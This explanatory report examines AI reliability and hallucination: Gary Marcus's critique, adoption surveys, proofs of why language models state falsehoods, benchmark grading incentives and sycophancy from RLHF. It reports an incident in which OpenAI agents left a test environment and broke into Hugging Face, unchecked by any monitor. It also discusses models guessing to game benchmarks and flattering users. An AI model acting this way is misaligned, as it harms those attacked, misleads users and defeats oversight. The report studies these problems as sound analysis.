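# Can current AI systems be trusted in high-stakes use? Reliability, misinformation and the evidence

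## The argument that unreliable AI endangers truth

A language model is a computer system trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Language models underlie chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the AI summaries above search results, and AI agents, which use tools to do things like search, edit files or make payments. Their answers are often right, but some are false, and the false ones are usually written as fluently and confidently as the rest.

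Critics argue that companies are building AI systems into daily life faster than anyone can make them reliable, and that truth and democratic debate will suffer as a result. The most prominent critic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, who has made this argument since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. His argument combines claims about machines with claims about people, and some of these could be true even if others are false.

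### How a language model produces text

Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1) \cdot P(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$

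Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until this product is high for text that people wrote. The model is therefore scored on how well it fits that text. If a true sentence and a false one appear equally often in similar contexts, the model scores the same for predicting either.

If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.05 (invented numbers). Sampling from these probabilities will produce "Sydney" about one time in twenty, and nothing in the resulting sentence will show that the model chose a less likely token. Always choosing the most likely token removes this randomness, but that only helps when the most likely token is the true one, and for an obscure fact it may not be.

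Companies then train the model further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, which makes correct answers more likely. Many products also fetch web pages for the model to write from. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, accepts that such additions improve factual accuracy but argues that false statements persist because the text still comes from predicting a likely next word. The basic loop has no step that compares a finished sentence with a record of the facts and holds it back if the two disagree. Engineers can add such a check from outside, but this doesn't change the model itself, which Marcus called "autocomplete on steroids" in GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*.

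### Accuracy, reliability and two kinds of falsehood

Accuracy is the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over many tasks. Reliability is how dependably a system behaves: whether it gives consistent results across runs, stays stable under small changes of wording, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited harm when it fails. Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in reliability. For example, each might answer 95 of 100 questions about drug doses correctly. If one always fails on the same five, all of them about infants, a hospital can stop using it for infants. If the other fails on a different five each time, the hospital has to check every answer.

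Unreliability matters most in high-stakes use, where a single error can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or vote. High average accuracy across many tasks doesn't reduce the harm to a person who received a wrong answer.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it, and disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. A hallucination that reaches a reader is therefore misinformation, but its origin is different from that of human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motivated reasoning or an intention to mislead. According to Shao, a language model has no intent and lacks the awareness of its own knowledge that it would need to notice a fabrication. Shao's opening example is Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's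 search results, which in February 2025 cited as fact an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers.

Hallucinations are harder for fact-checkers to find than propaganda, because a propagandist has a subject and fact-checkers know roughly where to look. A hallucination can concern anything, including matters nobody would bother to lie about, and it may appear only once, in a private conversation that no fact-checker will see. Shao adds that people may be less likely to challenge a false statement with no identifiable author or agenda. Users can also contribute, since vague or contradictory questions make fabrication more likely. Shao treats the idea that the fluent tone of these answers makes them more persuasive than ordinary falsehoods as a guess that still needs testing.

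Shao explains hallucinations with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Training data, the training process and the checks on output are slices with holes in them, and a falsehood reaches the user when the holes line up. Shao concludes from this that hallucinations are "structurally inevitable". Some hallucinations may be inevitable, but the Swiss cheese model doesn't predict how many there will be, and adding a safeguard that catches different errors would stop some of the falsehoods that now reach users. The rate already varies a good deal by subject. In one test Shao cites, ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

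### Marcus's case, from 2022 to 2026

Marcus (2022) made the first widely read version of this argument within weeks of ChatGPT's release. His essay *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves*, reprinted in *Communications of the ACM*, called the new systems "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society" because of three facts in combination: they are inherently unreliable, with frequent errors of reasoning and fact; anyone can automate them to produce misinformation on an unprecedented scale; and they cost almost nothing to run. As an example of their unreliability, he gave an answer claiming that crushed porcelain in breast milk helps give an infant the nutrients it needs.

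On cost, Marcus compared the more than one million dollars a month that Russian troll farms spent during the 2016 election with the price of a custom-trained language model, then under 500,000 dollars. The comparison is not quite like for like, because it sets an organisation's whole monthly bill against the one-off price of a tool, and a troll farm also needs accounts, an audience and people who understand that audience. Marcus is surely right that the price of writing propaganda has collapsed, but the essay has no figure for the cost of getting anyone to read it.

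The essay's two main cases date from November and December 2022. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, three days after releasing it, once reports spread that it could generate political and scientific misinformation. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because too few of them were correct. Marcus saw the ban as the start of a "tidal wave". In both cases, though, experts who were looking for errors caught them quickly, on a site with moderators or in a research community already inclined to be suspicious. Marcus's point was that most of the internet is not like that.

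Marcus gave his fullest technical reason for calling current AI systems "inherently" unreliable in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann. He described an experiment from 1998 in which he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. An even binary number always ends in 0, so nothing in training had required the networks to produce a final 1. Marcus concluded that such networks are good at filling in between examples and poor at going beyond them, and he thinks this still holds for language models. Those networks were tiny by present standards, so the experiment is better as an explanation of the failure he expects than as evidence that it happens.

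By spring 2023 Marcus was putting more weight on speed. In April, Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported that he worried digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck", and that he had signed an open letter asking for a pause in building more powerful models. In a TED talk that month, *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) argued that truth and reason will not survive if people keep integrating untrustworthy technology into their lives at "dangerously high speeds". His technical remedy was to join neural networks, which learn well from data, to the explicit facts and rules of older, symbolic AI. His political remedy was a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI", wording that he quotes in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* from a companion article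 in *The Economist*.

That June, Marcus answered written questions from the US Senate. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) said the fundamental challenge was that AI moves faster than government, and that AI systems are opaque and nobody can predict their behaviour precisely.

Three years later, Marcus's central complaint is the same, but he now fears what the systems do as well as what they write. In *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, an interview of 31 August 2026, Brangham and Norris asked him about hundreds of OpenAI agents that had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Marcus blamed the overseers at least as much as the machines. One agent had produced text describing its own action as "arguably unauthorized", and OpenAI had no monitor good enough to act on it. He also said that a developer cannot simply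 tell such a system not to steal credentials and expect it to understand. He called for industry standards that evolve over time and criminal liability for companies that ignore them and cause harm.

Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, a post of 9 September, that the problem with AI is that it is "too unreliable", not too smart, and that people are giving it too much power to affect the world. His "p(doom)", the probability he gives to AI exterminating humanity, was low, but his "p(dystopia)" was high. He wanted a pause in building, or at least deploying, AI that nobody can trust until the laboratories could ensure reliability. Having lost faith in the US government, he leaned towards a public boycott as a last resort.

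In the post, Marcus also asks engineers to make determinism "the central mission", on the grounds that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. This seems to me the weakest step in his argument as stated. A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong every time. Search engines and route planners also never had the tools to break into anything. Marcus seems to want a system that follows instructions dependably, and determinism is at most part of that.

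On 29 September 2026 President Trump announced an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to "self-police" (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). Gary Marcus said the same day that self-regulation was "not enough" for AI safety (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Within a week he warned that "reckless" technology could lead to deaths (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

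Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, a post of 24 October, lists the harms of generative AI as wholesale disinformation, phishing, fake pornography of real people, surveillance, a wave of hacking, and "cognitive surrender", roughly the habit of letting the machine do one's thinking. The main benefit he lists is help with coding. He concedes that the damage to employment has been more modest than some people expected, and concludes that it is "not hard to make the argument" that generative AI has been a net detriment. The cautious wording is appropriate, because he does not quantify the harms and benefits and so the net effect cannot be calculated from his list.

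### How many people use these systems

Adoption has been fast. OpenAI said in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that draws on Bloomberg. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) had reported at the end of July that ChatGPT had passed one billion, less than four years after its launch.

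These are a company's counts of its own customers. Microsoft publishes a broader estimate, which covers 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of the world's working-age people, or roughly a billion, used AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 33.0% in the United States, and averaged 16.2% across the global South, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

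Far fewer people get news this way. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism bases its yearly Digital News Report on an online survey, which reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets in 2026, according to the University of Oxford. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. Chatbots are used for news by 17% of the youngest age group and 5% of the oldest, and use is highest among people who already follow the news closely.

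| Reuters Institute survey, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news weekly | 10% (7% in 2025) |
| Name AI as their main news source | 1% |
| Trust news from chatbots, all respondents | 20% |
| Trust news from chatbots, chatbot users | 44% |
| Trust news from chatbots, non-users | 17% |

In the 27 markets where the survey included a question about clicking through from a chatbot to the original news source, 4% of all respondents said they always or often do so. About 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so somewhat under half of these users say they regularly click through. When they click, they are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or find out more about its source. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true rate of checking may be lower.

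The 10% figure also excludes AI text that people read outside standalone chatbots, such as the summaries above search results, which they may not notice were written by a model. Shao cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features and only 64% realised it.

### The argument as four premises

Reduced to its parts, the argument that unreliable AI endangers truth needs all of the following:

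1. The systems err unpredictably.
2. People do not catch the errors.
3. Falsehoods, accidental and deliberate, change what people believe.
4. Deployment outruns the fixes.

How unpredictable errors and missed errors work together is easiest to see in a formula. Let $N$ be the number of AI answers that people act on in a week, $e$ the share that are wrong, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that somebody catches in time. The number of errors that get through is

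$N \cdot e \cdot (1 - c)$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI systems give a billion answers a week, 1% are wrong, and people catch nine in ten of the errors. A million errors then get through each week. If developers halve the error rate while use doubles, the total is still a million. Unpredictability does harm by lowering $c$, the share of errors caught, because people who don't know where a system tends to fail can't focus their checking there and must check everything or rely on luck. A low error rate may also reduce $c$, because a tool that is nearly always right gives its users little reason to keep checking.

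These two premises are enough for high-stakes use. If a system's errors are unpredictable and the people around it do not catch them, nobody should rely on it unchecked for a drug dose or a court filing. A wrong dose harms the patient whatever the electorate believes and however slowly the system is deployed. But it follows only that a hospital should not rely on the system unchecked. A checked system, or even an unchecked one, might still do better than what the patient would otherwise get, which may be a tired doctor or no doctor.

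The larger conclusion, that AI endangers truth and democratic debate, also needs the other two premises. False sentences pose little danger to debate if few people read them and fewer believe them, and the danger would be temporary if developers were fixing the errors faster than companies spread the products. Of these two premises, Marcus's call for a pause needs only the one that products are spreading faster than their errors are fixed. An agent that breaks into a company's computers is reason enough to want a pause, whether or not it changes anybody's mind.

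Deliberate falsehood does not fit this argument well. A propagandist does not need the model to err, and a perfectly reliable model that wrote whatever he asked would serve him better. Marcus recognised this in 2022, when he wrote that for such people hallucinations are "not an obstacle, but a virtue", since a flood of inconsistent stories still leaves readers unsure what to trust. Making models more reliable would therefore do little against disinformation, and could make it worse. The arguments about accidental and deliberate falsehood need separate evidence, and the two problems probably need separate remedies.

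Critics of the argument reply that errors are falling quickly, so judgments about the chatbots of 2022 may no longer apply to current ones. They also say that effects on belief are overstated, because a falsehood has to reach people and persuade them before it can damage public debate. Finally, they argue that reliability depends on the whole system, including people and checks, so an erratic model can still be part of a dependable service. Critics who make this last point can accept everything Marcus says about the model and dispute only how many errors get past the people and checks around it. That number will differ between a hospital where a pharmacist reads every prescription and a person at home alone using a chatbot to get advice about a sick child.

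## Theory of why language models state falsehoods

In 2022, Marcus called AI systems "inherently" unreliable, based on a list of bad answers and an explanation drawn from his own small networks of 1998. Computer scientists have since proved that certain kinds of false statement follow from the way developers train language models. But every proof has assumptions, and the conclusions depend largely on whether a system must answer or can decline.

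The best-known account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argues that hallucinations begin in pretraining and survive post-training because of how developers grade models. Pretraining on text produces a "base model", and post-training is the later training on human ratings and other feedback. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

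### From writing to judging

If the training text contains falsehoods, a model will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues rule out this cause by assuming that every training text is true, and ask whether a base model would still make errors. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training data. But both are poor models of language, and their proof concerns models that fit the language well.

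The proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can serve as the sorter, since it gives every statement a probability. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of plausible false statements and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of valid ones. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

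$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") is the share of test items that the sorter gets wrong. The last term, $\delta$, compares how often the model produces statements above the cut-off with how often such statements occur in real text.

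The factor of two arises in both kinds of error the sorter can make. The first is passing a false statement. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model produces any that pass with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice that share. The second is rejecting true statements. Suppose statements below the cut-off make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is small, the model also produces statements below the cut-off about 30% of the time. Very little of that can be true, because there are few true statements and each one below the cut-off has a tiny probability. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore false, which is about twice the 15% of the test that the sorter wrongly rejects.

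Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. If a model produced statements above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its training score, so training tends to remove the mismatch. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain.

For example, suppose the training data contains nothing about a certain woman's birthday and the model has to name a date. A well-fitted model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is 1/364 because there are 364 wrong dates, so every date falls just below it. The sorter therefore correctly rejects all the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%.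 This matches the error rate of a random guess, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

Spelling and grammar are different because they follow patterns that a model can learn from some examples and apply to others. The sorter therefore does well, and the formula allows a low error rate.

### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into a prediction requires knowing how often people will ask about facts that are missing from the training data. Nobody can count those facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much remains unseen from the share of observations that are of things seen exactly once. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

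Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. Let $sr$, the singleton rate, be the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%,

$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The correction terms matter for small collections. Taking $\delta$ as zero, a million training examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. The paper also proves that some calibrated method can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so for arbitrary facts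 this floor is close to the best that calibrated models can do.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of once-only facts. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the formula, in which greater miscalibration ($\delta$) allows a lower error rate.

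Commercial chatbots show the same weakness. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear many times in the training data.

References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear in many places and the singleton rate should be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, a type of model poorly suited to the task, because a neural network stores exact titles less dependably than a database does. This is consistent with a low singleton rate, which sets only a minimum for the error rate. Nobody can therefore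 infer a model's error rate on a subject from the singleton rate alone.

Errors from this second cause are also easier to fix. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3, partly because models receive text as tokens such as "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D.

Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that giving up calibration, which forces errors, is not enough to prevent hallucination. They look at a simpler quantity, innovation, which is the probability that a model produces a statement that was not in its training data. A model without innovation cannot hallucinate because it only repeats true training statements, but a model with innovation hallucinates with high probability. More training data alone doesn't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

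The result depends heavily on the assumption that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned the rules of addition can correctly add two numbers that nobody has ever added in writing. Das and Srivastava have shown that producing new statements is dangerous where there is nothing to generalise from. It is an empirical question how much of what people ask chatbots is like birthdays and how much is like addition.

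### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it has no record of. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining. If $p$ is the chance that a guess is right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better however small $p$ is, as it does on an exam without negative marking.

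"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers on a ten-point scale. An admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last two rows below show the same results with a penalty for wrong answers.

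| SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (points per 100 questions, no penalty) | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many false answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% of questions correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

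The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for guessing is then

$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At 25% confidence, a guess earns 0.25 on average under ordinary grading. With $t$ at 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the same guess earns 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2, so abstaining is better. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

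| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 25% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.5 | −1 |

Negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers, is an old practice that some national exams use. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should adopt this rule. A separate hallucination test would not be enough, because developers could still raise their scores on all the other benchmarks by training models to guess.

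They tested this on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple safeguard had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Ordinary grading made the safeguard look harmful, because accuracy fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four scores. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the rule, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

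This is good evidence that ordinary grading makes caution look bad, but weaker evidence about what causes hallucinations in the products people use. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact or because training has rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. GPT-5-mini is a reason not to blame leaderboards for everything. OpenAI released it while accuracy was still the usual headline figure, even though it left 63% of these questions unanswered, so developers can evidently choose to accept a lower accuracy score. Blaming the whole field's benchmarks is also convenient for a developer's employees, though that does not make the arithmetic wrong.

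### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that language models will hallucinate whatever the training data and grading. They define a world in which every question has one correct answer, given by a function $f$ that a computer could calculate. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

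They then use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models (with each stage of training as a separate entry) as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Now define the truth so that it disagrees with model 0 on question 0, with model 1 on question 1, and so on down the diagonal:

$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i)$ for every $i$

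Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to question $i$ is instead chosen to differ from the answers of all the models from 0 to $i$, then every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. Using a bigger model or more data doesn't help, because the resulting model is already on the list.

The proof by Xu and colleagues is mathematically sound, but it has little bearing on chatbots. Its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, and has no connection to anything a person would want to know. The argument also applies to every computer program, including the symbolic systems that Marcus favours. The paper also gives some natural examples, such as listing every string of $n$ characters from a two-letter alphabet. This takes exponentially many steps, so a model limited to fewer steps cannot do it, but that failure is unlikely to mislead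 a chatbot's user.

A model can make infinitely many errors that are harmless in practice, if it fails only on questions nobody asks, such as those more than a million words long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved a general version of this point. With enough good training data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, even where the diagonal argument holds. They conclude that when real systems fail, the cause is the data or the algorithms. However, the theorem only shows what is possible in principle, because "enough" may be more data than anyone will ever have, as it is for birthdays that nobody has published.

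The most natural reply to the inevitability argument is that a system need not answer every question. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem is "inapplicable" when a system receives outside knowledge about the truth, for example from a database. The second concession needs qualifying, because a model together with its database is still a computer program, and one could construct a diagonal "truth" to defeat the pair. But if the database is correct, that constructed truth would have to contradict the facts, so it is no cause for concern.

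Any system can avoid errors by never answering, so a useful measure is how many questions it can answer without ever being wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines this limit. In ordinary arithmetic, some statements have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program can say yes to every statement with a proof and no to every statement with a disproof, even if it may abstain on the rest. A system that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have an answer.

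Imamura notes that this limit disappears in simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition alone, and that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems err. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, because a system can decline to answer, but declining makes it less useful. For a drug dose, that loss is probably worth accepting. For a general chatbot, it is a commercial problem, because customers may prefer a competitor that always answers.

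Looking things up in a good source lets a system answer more questions safely, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Training on approval

Sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, can lead a model to give a false answer even when it would answer a neutral question correctly. It comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of post-training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

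If the people comparing answers sometimes prefer the agreeable one to the correct one, the reward model learns that agreement is a mark of quality. Further training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual set-up, the trained model's probability for an answer $y$ is proportional to

$\pi_0(y) \cdot e^{r(y)/\beta}$

where $\pi_0$ is the probability before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the answer that endorses a user's mistake 55% of the time and the answer that corrects it 45% of the time. The reward model then scores endorsement higher by the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that at first endorsed such mistakes half the time would end up doing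 so 88% of the time.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which annotators chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. Imamura cites Nirman and colleagues, who found in 2024 that many users prefer a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. If so, training models on human approval discourages them from admitting ignorance as well as from disagreeing with users, and better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

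It is less certain how much of the sycophancy in real products comes from this mechanism. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that many evaluations have shown where sycophancy appears but not what causes it, and that only some types grow stronger after RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot express everything a rater values. Even if that is right, developers can use other signals, such as tasks with checkable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* lists several methods intended to reduce sycophancy, including specially written training examples.

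### What "inherently" can mean

Marcus's word fits well in one case, when a base model must answer questions about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts. The model will then state falsehoods even if its training data is perfectly clean. Kalai and colleagues stress that their proof covers any method of fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not it works by predicting the next word, so the result doesn't depend on the model being what Marcus called "autocomplete on steroids". A symbolic database has no record of an unpublished birthday either, but it returns nothing, while a base model returns a date.

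"Inherently" is too strong a word for the products people use, which are not base models. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". That slightly understates how inherent the problem is, since developers make these models by training them on the pretraining objective that Kalai and colleagues blame. Still, developers can train a model to abstain, which removed a great many false answers in the case of GPT-5-mini. Models guess when they could abstain, and agree with mistaken users, largely because of what developers and raters reward. Changing the rewards may be difficult and expensive, but no theorem rules it out.

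Marcus also says that the errors are unpredictable. The theory predicts roughly where they will cluster, namely in rare facts, exact references and tasks for which the model's form is poorly suited. But it still supports his claim as far as users are concerned, because they cannot see how often a fact appeared in the training data. To them, a question about a famous chemist's birthday looks like the same kind of question as one about an obscure chemist's. Sycophancy adds errors that depend on how the user phrased the question.

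Marcus's explanation is that neural networks fill in between their examples and fail beyond them. The birthday theorem does not address this claim about generalisation. Kalai and colleagues allow for such failures as distribution shift, where a question differs greatly from the training text, but they prove no rate for them. These theorems also do not cover actions. An agent can break into another company's computers without stating anything false, so the complaint Marcus was pressing by 2026 needs different evidence. Even for plain factual questions, the proofs give minimum error rates for base models under idealised conditions, and only tests can show how often a finished product is wrong.

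## Controlled tests of consistency and factual accuracy

How often a finished chatbot is wrong depends on what people ask and how they phrase it. Controlled tests make models easy to compare by giving each one the same questions under the same conditions, often several times. But the scores also depend on what the researchers count as a success and what total they divide by, so two tests that both report a "hallucination rate" can rank the same models in opposite orders.

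### Right once and right every time

When a model attempts the same task $k$ times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can run every attempt and discard the ones that crash, but a shop that lets an agent issue refunds needs pass^k because it can't discard a wrong refund.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (pass@k) is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed (pass^k) is $p^k$. A model that is right 98% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in four attempts, but has only a 92% chance of succeeding every time. The same calculation applies to a long task in which every step must go right, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing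 a hundred steps without an error.

| Success on one attempt | All of 4 | All of 16 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | 72% | 13% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a given model finds some questions harder than others and tends to fail on the same ones again. In the hospital example, both systems answer 95 of 100 questions about drug doses correctly. The system that always fails on the same five gets 95% of the questions right four times in a row, compared with 81% for the system that fails on a random five each time. So $p^k$ is a pessimistic estimate of pass^k when the same questions are repeated, because for the same average accuracy, any difference in difficulty between questions makes pass^k higher.

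Steps within a task depend on each other in more complicated ways. An agent that notices a failed step and tries again will do better than 37%. But an uncaught error can lead to more errors, because the model reads its own earlier output as part of the text it is continuing. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations with chatbots and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. When errors cluster like this, more runs are flawless than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the bad runs contain more errors.

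### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers work at Google, mostly at its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and published the exam in November 2026 with results for 18 models.

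Humanity's First Exam has 544 prompts, some with images, in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. A person who can count the mugs without steam in one picture can count them in the next, so a model that can do only one has a gap in its ability that a single question would probably miss.

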